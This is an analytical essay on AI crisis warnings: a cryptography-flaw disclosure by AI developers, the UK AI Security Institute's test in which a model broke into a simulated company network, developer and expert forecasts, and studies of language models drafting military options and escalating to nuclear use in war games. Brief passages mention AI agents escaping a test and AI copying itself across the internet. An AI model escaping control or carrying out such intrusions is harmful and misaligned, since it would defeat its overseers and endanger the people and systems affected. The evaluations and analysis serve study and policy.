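Bitcoin owners reacted before anyone had told them whether the discovery affected them. Bitcoin traded above $59,000 on Wednesday afternoon. On Thursday it fell by almost 14 per cent before recovering somewhat, according to The Korea Times' *Bitcoin tumbles nearly 14% as encryption alert dents sentiment* (2026). ETV Bharat's *Why A Cybersecurity Scare Sent Bitcoin And Other Cryptocurrencies Down Sharply?* (2026) reports a price of $48,260 by Friday afternoon, which is a fall of at least 18 per cent in two days. allAfrica's *Bitcoin Slides Toward $50,000 As Encryption Fears Drive Investors* (2026) puts the loss across all cryptocurrencies at about $200 billion on Thursday and another $100 billion on Friday.

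Other causes contributed to bitcoin's fall, since it had already dropped from about $97,000 earlier in the year and investors were expecting higher interest rates. The S&P 500 rose only 0.1 per cent on Thursday, while shares in three large cybersecurity companies gained about 14 per cent each. One explanation is that investors expected banks to replace their encryption in time and doubted that bitcoin could. A bank can order an upgrade, but nobody runs bitcoin, so its users around the world would have to coordinate a change. According to LB.ua, the NSA had listed elliptic-curve methods among those to replace. Bitcoin's owners can learn little about the new discovery from this, because quantum computers threaten those methods anyway.

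HeadTopics' *Bitcoin falls below $52,000 as NSA warns of quantum threat to encryption* reports that Anthropic's shares rose 8.3 per cent on Thursday but gives no cause. The NSA's warning did not yet name Anthropic among the companies that had found the weaknesses, but the Financial Times did so the same day. A developer with listed shares may sometimes gain from news that its models are dangerously capable, whereas the usual worry is that it will play a danger down.

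#### What the companies have not disclosed

The statement of 5 December cleared up some of the confusion. The two companies confirmed that the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers, did not affect the post-quantum standards and were not an immediate threat to the public. They had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

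They did not reveal which systems are affected, how much easier an attack becomes, or whether it needs a quantum computer. They also said they would not publish their methods or exact discovery timelines.

Without the dates, outsiders cannot check how quickly the companies notified the government. The companies say they did so "promptly", but "recent months" could mean eight weeks or half a year. It is also not public how long the NSA then took to confirm the result, ask for the pause and warn others. If the discovery came in October, the whole sequence was quick for a problem of this kind, but if it came in the spring, adversaries had perhaps eight more months of messages to store while the messages' owners knew nothing about the problem. California's reporting deadline would probably not have helped, because a mathematical discovery is not a critical safety incident under that law.

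The missing dates would also be the obvious way to rule out that Anthropic's share sale affected the timing of the disclosure. Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November, according to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026). There is no evidence that the sale affected the timing, and the government had a say in when the disclosure was made. The companies may have a good reason to keep the dates from the public, since a date could help a rival work out which generation of model made the discovery, but they could still give the dates to officials in confidence.

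The companies' own plans are perhaps the best public evidence of how seriously they take the problem. They had expected the move to post-quantum cryptography to take several years, but now plan to finish by mid-2027, about three and a half years before the British date for the most urgent systems. This might mean they know the danger is closer than officials admit, or equally that they have unusually valuable secrets to protect and plenty of engineers. A hospital network with old equipment could not move that quickly, whatever the threat.

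### Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026

Eight months earlier, Anthropic had warned about a model, Claude Mythos Preview. On 7 April it announced that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It decided not to release the model to the general public, and disclosed that it had been discussing with US officials how the model could be used in attack and defence.

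Anthropic had outside security contractors check part of this claim. They reviewed 198 of the model's reports and gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89 per cent of them. But more than 99 per cent of the flaws had no fix yet, so the company described only a few. For some others it published a hash, a short code computed from a document. The hash does not reveal the document's contents, but once Anthropic releases the document, anyone can verify that the company had written it by April.

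The first companies to receive early access were mostly large technology and security firms, along with one big bank, JPMorgan Chase. Organisations without access had to wait for software makers to release fixes.

Officials passed the warning on quickly. The same week, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called the heads of large American banks to a meeting about the risk. British ministers wrote an open letter asking businesses to strengthen their basic defences. Little is public about what Anthropic told financial supervisors directly, so it is hard to judge whether they received anything more specific than the announcement.

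The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had access to Mythos Preview and published its own results within a week. In its main test, the model had to break into a simulated company network. AISI divided the attack into 32 steps, from first looking around the network to taking it over completely, and estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours. It gave the model ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

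Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole simulated attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, also from Anthropic. It did not complete a second simulation, which involved industrial control equipment.

Three successes in ten attempts give only a rough success rate, with a standard 95 per cent confidence interval of about 7 to 65 per cent. The network also had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not conclude that the model would succeed against a well-protected company. The test did not cover Anthropic's claim about thousands of flaws in real software. It did show officials that the model could carry out a long attack against a weakly defended network, which was close to what a bank supervisor needed to know.

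### Secrecy and outside checking

The case for keeping the cryptographic methods secret is strong. A software maker can often repair a flaw within weeks, after which publishing the details does little harm. Replacing cryptography takes years, and some of it sits in hardware that nobody can update. According to a report cited by ITPro, only 27 per cent of companies were on course to introduce the necessary protection in time. A published method would help attackers until the remaining companies caught up. It would also help them read messages they had already stored, which no upgrade can protect.

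The argument for outside checking is that everyone who has publicly judged the severity is either involved or got their information from someone who is. The companies have reputations and share prices to protect, and the government wants people to upgrade without panicking. At Macondo, BP's figures went largely unchallenged until outsiders had a video to work from. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. They were right about the evidence, but they had not seen the findings, so their view is little guide to the size of the problem.

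Because Anthropic's lattice papers made their methods public, outside cryptographers could work out how much computation an attack would need. In ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*, Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM explains that even 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations would fall well short of what the attack needs against the weakest versions of the two standards. That number has about 300 digits, and no realistic machine could perform so many operations. The NCSC also concluded that the research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, and organisations could carry on with their upgrades. Lyubashevsky helped develop the standards, so he is not neutral, but anyone with the training can check his reasoning.

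OpenAI and Anthropic argue that cryptography gains trust by surviving repeated attempts to break it. They also cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. These are good arguments for continuing the tests, and they are hard to reconcile with the NSA's request for a pause. Goldwasser's view also weakens the case for indefinite secrecy. If adversaries will probably find the same weaknesses, withholding the methods only allows time for upgrades. Secrecy also depends on the developers' security, and CBS News notes that thieves might steal code-breaking methods from AI companies.

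Separating the method from the judgement of severity resolves much of the disagreement. A few cryptographers with no stake in either company could examine the method in confidence, then publish whether they agree with the official assessment and how sure they are. AISI did something similar for Mythos Preview when it published a success rate but no attack instructions. The companies could also publish hashes of their results and dates now, as Anthropic did in April, so others can check the record later.

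Even a careful summary would reveal something. If reviewers announced that a particular system would be unsafe by 2029, adversaries would know where to look. Officials might therefore reasonably keep the system's name secret for some months. That risk is a weaker reason to withhold the reviewers' names or the fact that a review took place.

### How usable the warnings were

| Test | Cryptography warning | Mythos Preview warning |
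|---|---|---|
| In time? | Unknown without the discovery date | Before general release, but before most flaws had repairs |
| Feasible? | Yes for organisations that had started upgrading; hardly for bitcoin owners | Yes for organisations with access; others could mainly improve basic defences |
| Explicit about consequences and confidence? | No figures, and two judgements that readers struggled to combine | Partly, thanks to AISI's completion rate and its account of the test's limits |
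| Comparable with alternatives? | No estimate of what upgrading in 2027 rather than 2031 would save | No estimate of the risk under wider or narrower access |
| Revisable? | No stated sign that would speed up or relax the advice | Yes, since AISI could repeat its test and Anthropic could change who had access |

The NSA's instruction was the most specific part of either warning. An agency could start listing its vulnerable systems the same afternoon, and the list would be useful even if the discovery turned out to be minor. The Mythos announcement gave most organisations less to act on, but it had much better supporting evidence.

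Neither warning would have helped a minister decide how much to spend. Suppose a health ministry can replace the encryption on its patient records by 2031 within its normal budget, or by the end of 2027 if it postpones other repairs. To choose, the minister needs a rough probability that someone could break the old encryption between those dates, and some idea of who could do it. "Significant" could mean a 2 per cent chance or a 40 per cent chance. The companies and the NSA could have given a probability range without revealing the method, perhaps with a date for reviewing it.

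## Forecasts from developers, expert panels and AI systems

The health minister lacks a numerical forecast. Officials ask developers what a model will be able to do by a given date, how soon someone is likely to do serious harm with it, and how a current crisis will develop. Developers have much better evidence on some of these questions than on others.

Developers' forecasts are best on capability. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that large developers work with unreleased models weeks before the public sees them, and have early training data on later models months ahead. When forecasting harmful events, a developer knows about attempts to misuse its own models and about its own near misses, but not how well a power company has protected its computers or what criminals are planning with a rival's model. Once a crisis has begun, the developer can check its logs to see what its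 model did in the last hour, but it has no special insight into how a hostile government or a frightened market will react.

### What developers have predicted

In early 2025 the White House asked companies for advice on a national AI plan. Anthropic (2025) replied in a letter of 6 March that "powerful AI" could emerge "as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Anthropic meant a system that matches Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, operates a computer as a person would, works alone for days or weeks, and can control laboratory equipment. The letter's introduction is more definite, stating that powerful AI will arrive "during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. On its website, Anthropic wrote that it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027. An official would plan quite differently for systems that could arrive by the end of 2027 than for systems expected by the spring of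 that year.

As of early December 2026, it is unclear whether the forecast will prove correct. AI systems can now solve important open problems in mathematics. But METR investigated Anthropic's research for 11 weeks and found that human researchers were still in control and used AI mostly as an assistant, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic's letter gave no test for whether a system qualifies, so people may still disagree about this when the forecast period ends.

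Other forecasts are easier to judge. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) tracks Amodei's claim that AI would write 90 per cent of code by 2025. 龙's *罕见！“AI巨头”呼吁全球暂停AI开发，警告模型正逐步具备“自我升级”能力* reports that Claude was writing over 80 per cent of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026, so Amodei was probably too early even about his own company. Anthropic did better on hacking, where it expected in its letter dramatic advances over the next two to four years, and Mythos Preview arrived 13 months later.

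It is too early to check Anthropic's more recent warnings. In June 2026 it estimated that an AI able to design its own successor without human help was about two years away, or less. On 12 October it wrote that AI might start copying itself uncontrollably across the internet within months, according to ČT24's *Lídři v oblasti AI čekají na „AIpokalypsu“. Obávají se hněvu veřejnosti*. OpenAI wants to have an AI researcher by March 2028, but that is a target rather than a forecast, and the company can spend money to meet it.

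METR's investigation is the best evidence that developers know things about capability that outsiders don't. It found that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The blogger Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the Hugging Face investigators, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had already estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times.

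Other forecasters revised their estimates after seeing the report. The AI Futures Project, which regularly estimates when AI will reach certain abilities, had barely changed its dates in its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026). In November it moved those dates five months earlier, according to The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026). However, the evidence came partly from Anthropic, which supplied the benchmark index and redacted some of the key findings.

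### How uncertain the present is

A model's current abilities are also hard to measure. METR estimates a model's task horizon, which is the time a skilled human would need for a software task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Its estimate for Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks.

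This uncertainty carries over into any forecast based on the measurement. If the horizon doubles every four months, going from 8.5 to 55 hours takes about 2.7 doublings, or nearly 11 months. Two analysts who agree on the speed of progress could therefore disagree by almost a year about when a model will manage a month-long task.

Mythos Preview's horizon falls to 3 hours and 6 minutes if the model has to succeed 80 per cent of the time. Criminals who can try an attack repeatedly may care about the longer figure, but a hospital that needs the right answer on the first attempt should use the shorter one.

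### What the expert panels expected

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters, who have an exceptional record of predicting events. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

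Different definitions explain some of the apparent gap of more than twenty years between the panel's forecast and Anthropic's. The panel's definition requires a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation and costs no more than five times as much as human labour. A model that could do Nobel Prize-winning work in chemistry would not meet this definition if it were a mediocre auditor.

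The panels have a record of underestimating AI. In the same survey, experts expected the best 80 per cent horizon to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of just over three hours for Mythos Preview. In an earlier tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance and experts an 8.6 per cent chance to the gold-level performance that AI systems achieved at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

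An event with a 2.3 per cent chance sometimes happens, so one miss proves little. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes a long run of misses in the same direction. It also describes a defence of the forecasters, which is that because AI abilities tend to improve together, the misses may amount to one large mistake about the years since 2022. Even so, an official should probably expect a benchmark result earlier than the date a panel gives.

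Specialist knowledge seems to have helped less than one might expect. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had resolved by mid-2025.

### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events to which she gives a 20 per cent chance happen about a fifth of the time. The Brier score measures accuracy more fully. Take each forecast probability *p*, subtract the outcome *o* (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), square the difference, and average over all *N* forecasts:

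Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*p* − *o*)²

A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. Suppose hackers attack a ministry in one week in every five, and three advisers give a probability at the start of each week.

| Adviser | Forecast in the four quiet weeks | Forecast in the week of the attack | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 20% | 20% | 0.16 |
| Discerning | 10% | 80% | 0.016 |
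| Alarmist | 80% | 80% | 0.52 |

The steady adviser's forecasts are perfectly calibrated but don't help in deciding when to call in extra staff. The alarmist can truthfully claim to have predicted the attack but has the worst score of the three.

Nobody can score most developers' warnings this way, because they lack a probability, a date or a clear definition of the event. Amodei has given a probability, estimating a 10 to 25 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome from AI, but such estimates concern a single event that may never happen. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who has offered an estimate himself, calls them "a wild guess" in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

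### A major event within a year

The insiders who spoke to Axios in October 2026 gave no probability either. Many believed that a major event "will occur" in six to 12 months, in the wording that Ya Libnan reprinted, while NDTV softened this to "could occur". Assume, for illustration, a 50 per cent chance within 12 months, at a constant rate. If *m* is the chance in any one month, given that nothing has happened yet, then the chance of twelve quiet months in a row is:

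(1 − *m*)<sup>12</sup> = 0.5, so *m* = 1 − 0.5<sup>1/12</sup> ≈ 0.056

Even a 50 per cent chance of an event within a year implies only about a 5.6 per cent chance in any given month, if the risk is constant. Suppose the event would do $100 billion of damage, and suspending the most capable models for a month would cost businesses $10 billion. Even if the suspension were certain to work, it would prevent an expected loss of only $5.6 billion. Suspending them for the whole year would cost $120 billion and prevent an expected loss of $50 billion.

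Officials can prepare without knowing which month a crisis will come. If a rehearsed shutdown, backup systems and a tested contact list cost $1 billion and halved the damage, they would save $25 billion on average over the year. An official who believes the insiders should therefore start preparing now and hold the emergency order until there is more specific evidence. If agents have just escaped from a test, the risk for the coming week may be far above the 1.3 per cent that the annual figure implies.

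The result depends on the size of the damage. Amodei has warned that a swarm of AI agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, a scenario that one security executive called "far-fetched", according to Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens*. If the damage were $500 billion, a month's suspension would prevent an expected loss of $28 billion and would be worth its cost if it worked. But it probably wouldn't work completely, because it would not stop open-weight models.

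The panels are much less alarmed. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70 per cent. Both groups gave a one in four chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2031. Multiplying these figures gives roughly 15 to 18 per cent by 2031, or 3 to 4 per cent a year. The insiders may have had a smaller event in mind, since a cyberattack could close a country's banks for days without reaching either threshold. Both groups also answered before the Hugging Face attack.

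Definitions like these can exclude events that an official cares about. The same experts gave a one in four chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028. Two days after the survey closed, the US government issued the order that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. The order didn't count as such a restriction because Anthropic had already released the model.

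### Forecasts made by AI systems

The obvious advantage of an AI forecaster in a crisis is speed. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost over $10,000 and take a week, whereas the startup FutureSearch offers one in ten minutes for a few dollars, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. When time is short, the faster turnaround may determine whether the principal gets a forecast at all.

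AI systems have also become much more accurate. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, in October 2025 the best model on ForecastBench, a test of predictions about real events, had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). In February 2026 the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027. By July, several systems were statistically level with superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. On 5 September AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup against hundreds of entrants, and the winning system had been built by one person in under 150 hours.

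Several limitations make these results slightly less convincing. ForecastBench last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it compares newer AI systems with an extrapolation from older human scores. *Not So Fast* emphasizes this problem. Its publisher, Good Judgment, has a commercial interest because it sells human forecasts, but the Forecasting Research Institute lists the same problem among its own caveats. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, adds that ForecastBench gives entrants the current market price on some questions, and that none of 527 forecasters, human or machine, reliably beat that price. The human entrants in the Metaculus Cup were not necessarily the world's best forecasters.

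#### Whether the skill transfers to a crisis

These tests mostly reward skill at questions that close within months and have plenty of past data, such as the price of oil or the number of casualties in a continuing war. New geopolitical situations with little data make up only part of ForecastBench, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. In a crisis, officials also need forecasts on short-term questions with plenty of data, and AI systems could probably supply them. The startup Mantic has already worked for the British government, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

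Brier scores are of little use for judging forecasts of rare events. Suppose a catastrophe strikes in one month out of 100. A forecaster who gives it a 1 per cent chance every month scores 0.0099, and one who calls it impossible scores 0.0100. Telling them apart by their scores would take an enormous number of months, although the second forecaster's advice could do a great deal of harm.

A principal also needs to know what will happen if she chooses a particular option. Astral Codex Ten reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year ago, the systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts consulted by Astral Codex Ten thought the systems had improved but were still behind top superforecasters. Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. For example, officials tend to order shutdowns during the worst attacks,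 so a system that has learned from past cases may predict heavy damage after a shutdown and make the shutdown look like the cause.

A lack of information may be an even bigger problem. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of work at Metaculus, reports that removing an AI forecaster's access to search made its Brier score 3.6 times worse in one live test. In the first hours of an AI incident, the facts that matter are in the developer's logs and in secret intelligence, where a search engine can't find them. An AI forecast at that stage is best treated as an easily obtained second opinion, though it will improve if officials can give the system the private facts securely.

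### Allowing for the developer's interest

Developers told the White House very different things about AI in March 2025. Anthropic stressed the risks and asked for government testing. The five-page introduction to OpenAI's submission didn't mention AI risks, according to Transformer's *What AI companies want from Trump*. An OpenAI employee defended the company by saying it was "crafting their communication to the audience". By June 2026 both companies were warning of danger while trying to raise money. On 1 June Anthropic filed confidentially to sell shares, and on 4 June it published its forecast about self-improving AI. OpenAI filed on 8 June, as The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* reports.

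Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) gives two explanations for such warnings, fundraising and honesty. Both can be true, and METR's November findings suggest that Anthropic's claims about speed had some basis.

An official can allow for a developer's interests without deciding whether the developer is sincere. Suppose she starts with a 10 per cent chance that a danger is real. A disinterested adviser would warn her in 90 per cent of cases where the danger is real and 10 per cent of cases where it isn't, so a warning should raise her estimate to 50 per cent. A developer that gains from warnings might issue one in 90 per cent of real cases and 60 per cent of false ones, so its warning should raise her estimate to only about 14 per cent. If the same developer gives no warning, she can lower her estimate to about 3 per cent. After an accident with its own product, a developer's incentives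 probably reverse, so an admission of danger should count for more.

An official can get more out of a developer's warning by asking for the evidence behind it and having independent reviewers check it, as METR did at Anthropic. Asking a rival developer also helps, if only to find out how much of the forecast is opinion. In May 2026, for example, Anthropic and OpenAI were giving opposite forecasts about AI's effect on jobs, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026).

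Over several years, the most useful correction is to score forecasts for accuracy. Officials could require every forecast to include a probability, a date and an agreed test of whether the event has happened. If the White House had asked for these in March 2025, it could now be preparing to score Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI.

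## Crisis options written by AI models

Officials can ask a language model, an AI model that reads and writes text, to draft options for responding to a crisis. Military planners call these options "courses of action" and traditionally spend a lot of time writing and comparing several. A model can produce a first set within seconds.

### From a request to a list

Suppose a hostile navy has seized a merchant ship, and a defence minister wants options within an hour. Her staff give a model a task, such as "Draft four ways to free the crew", along with the required format, the minister's aims and the legal limits on force. Software adds intelligence reports, the positions of nearby ships and military doctrine. The model then writes the options piece by piece, using this material and what it learned in training. It usually chooses each piece with some randomness, so a second attempt can produce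 a different list.

*COA-GPT* (2024) describes an early research system that works roughly this way. According to *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs* (2025), a commander enters mission information as text or images, and the system gives the model military doctrine along with the request. The commander can then criticise a plan and get a revised one. Its developers compared it with a human expert and other AI methods in a militarised version of the video game StarCraft II, and reported that it produced sound plans faster. But the game has fixed rules and exact figures for every unit, so it is much easier to check whether a plan is feasible there than in a real crisis.

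Staff can ask the same model or another to score the options. Suppose a rescue raid gets 9 out of 10 for speed and 4 for avoiding a wider war, while negotiation backed by a blockade gets 5 and 9. With equal weights, negotiation wins by 7.0 to 6.5. If speed counts for 60 per cent, the raid wins by 7.0 to 6.6. A minister who sees only a map, a few lines on each option and a recommendation cannot tell that the ranking depends on a weight somebody chose.

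Errors can enter at every stage. If nobody has recorded that a helicopter carrier broke down this morning, the model may include the carrier in its plan for a raid. Secret facts are a particular problem. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said the department cannot train models on classified data in commercial data centres. A commercial model therefore probably lacks secret facts unless staff or software supply them with the request.

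The minister is less likely to notice an option that the model left out. If all the documents given to the model came from the navy, its list may not include asking a neutral country to mediate. If staff describe the seizure as a test of national resolve in their request, the options may rest on that premise without any examination of it. The options will read equally well whether they are based on a recent satellite image or a guess. An estimated 80 per cent chance of success means little unless the system's earlier estimates were well calibrated.

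### What is public about the US military

The software company Palantir built the Maven Smart System, a US military platform that combines intelligence and sensor data for commanders. Mazol said it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. tportal's *Pentagon prelomio*, citing Reuters, reports that a 9 March Pentagon memo called for making AI-supported decisions a cornerstone of strategy. Officials have disclosed much more about how Maven handles targets than about whether language models write options for commanders.

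Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said publicly that Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. In a sworn statement in June, he said Maven had enabled forces to use over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours. *Pentagon reveals Musk's Grok AI used in Iran war* (Gungor, 2026) reports that he credited Grok Gov, a government version of xAI's model Grok. Stanley was supporting xAI's side in a lawsuit over a data centre's power supply, so he had a reason to stress Grok's importance. How much of the work Grok did is also unclear. The Straits Times' *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran* reports that the government acknowledged in March that forces were still using Claude in the war, although it had ended its contracts with Anthropic in February.

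During the first wave of attacks, missiles hit an Iranian school and killed more than 160 people, most of them schoolgirls. According to Watson's *Killen mit KI*, there are signs that the missiles were American, and an initial inquiry pointed to outdated photographs. Nobody has proved that AI played a part. Outdated photographs can mislead a human planner as easily as a model, but a faster system leaves less time to notice the problem.

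The evidence that language models summarise material is official but general. Stanley's sworn statement, excerpted in Fields's *Pentagon AI chief* (2026), lists "report synthesis and generation" among Grok's functions. It also lists "military planning workflows", which might mean drafting courses of action or something much more routine. ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026) reports that Maven's users can weigh response options, which Stanley demonstrated in March, but people or conventional software could have written the options on the screen.

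The clearest example of a language model writing options comes from a Palantir sales demonstration, described in NDTV's *US Military Could Use AI Chatbots For War Planning, Palantir Demo Suggests*, which relays a report by Wired. An analyst asks a chatbot about unusual enemy activity. The chatbot suggests that an armoured battalion may be present, and the analyst can send a drone for more pictures. When the analyst asks for courses of action, the chatbot offers several, including an airstrike, long-range artillery and a ground team. The analyst can send these options to a commander for approval. After the commander chooses, the AI helps plan routes and assign jamming equipment.

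The Washington Post reported in March that the Pentagon used Claude and Maven while planning attacks on Iran. Gungor's summary of that report describes a system that identified and located possible targets, which is different from writing alternative plans. Neither the official statements nor these press reports identify an option that a model wrote and a commander then chose.

### War games with language models

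In 2024 Rivera and colleagues ran war games in which language models acted for invented nations. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), most of the models escalated suddenly and unpredictably, and some started arms races that in rare cases ended in the use of nuclear weapons.

Lamparth and colleagues, also in 2024, compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Payne (2026) writes in *AI Arms and Influence* that they found the models "significantly more aggressive" than the humans, while Jensen and colleagues write only that models can be more aggressive. Both agree that the models' choices depended on how the researchers described the scenario. The models in both 2024 studies are now several generations old, so their exact behaviour matters little today. The comparison with human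 experts is still valuable because Payne's experiment and the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues have no human players.

#### Payne's nuclear crises

Payne, of King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear superpowers loosely based on the early Cold War. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both players moved at the same time, and an occasional "accident" made an action more extreme than the player intended.

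| Model | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it reached strategic nuclear threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 33% | 86% | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25% | 38% | 79% | 29% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 75% | 64% | 36% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because the accident rule escalated lesser nuclear actions by GPT-5.2. No model chose any of the eight actions that conceded something to the opponent. The mildest action any model chose, a return to the starting position, made up 6.9 per cent of choices.

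The change in GPT-5.2's behaviour under deadlines matters most for crisis advice, because crises have deadlines. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. However, Payne used different scenarios for the games with deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change. Still, an official who adds "we must act by 6 pm" to a request may get more aggressive options.

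The rules of the game probably encouraged escalation. The side that took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the difference between the two sides' actions, and a large enough lead won the game. A model playing to win had little reason to concede anything. Payne also described one of the leaders to the models as unpredictable and tolerant of risk. Because no humans played under the same rules, it is hard to know how much of the aggression came from the models.

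#### The benchmark from CSIS and Scale AI

Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) and the company Scale AI, asked models to recommend an action to a real state. They wrote 151 scenarios: 76 concerned escalation by a nuclear power, and the rest covered arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. They then changed the country and added sentences to the scenarios to produce 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, with the options in random order, giving 380,560 responses.

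In the escalation scenarios, models could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. ERNIE recommended a nuclear option in 8 per cent of its responses and GLM in 23 per cent. Nearly all of these recommendations were for threats, and every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its responses. The table shows how often a model's five answers to the same escalation prompt agreed.

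| Model | All five answers the same | Some answers nuclear and some not |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5-300B | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3-235B | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |
| All models | 43% | 24% |

An official who asks DeepSeek only once might be advised to make a nuclear threat and never learn that a second attempt would have produced a milder recommendation. Asking five times would show that its answers vary and take little longer. Consistency doesn't guarantee good advice, though. Gemini was the most consistent model, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of responses.

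The advice also depended on the country. Averaged across the models, the share of nuclear options was 31 per cent for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States in otherwise identical scenarios. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines and some of the differences may be appropriate. Earlier foreign policy research they cite also found that models' recommendations differ widely and depend on the country.

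Wording that added pressure had a smaller effect. When the researchers added sentences describing a threat to the state's survival and mentioning a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response, DeepSeek's share of nuclear options rose by 8.3 percentage points, GPT-5.2's by 4.2 and GLM's by 4.1. The other five models showed no significant change. This gives some support to the worry that models follow a user's framing, but the effect depends on the model.

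### From a game to a ministry

GPT-5.2 took part in both experiments and looks far more dangerous in Payne's. Part of the difference comes from how the researchers counted. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns. If a model chose nuclear use 2 per cent of the time, independently on each turn, it would do so at least once in about 28 per cent of 16-turn games:

1 − 0.98<sup>16</sup> ≈ 0.28

GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 64 per cent of its games, so game length cannot explain everything. The scoring rules and the opponents' threats probably explain much of the rest. Neither figure is a good estimate of what the model would recommend to a real minister, who would have different aims and could ask questions.

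Even the language of a prompt can change what a model recommends. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a game between two fictional countries, one with nuclear weapons and one without. The researchers varied only the language. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. The researchers used a game partly because several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer a direct question about launching a strike. A model may therefore give advice in a game that it would refuse to give an official who asks directly.

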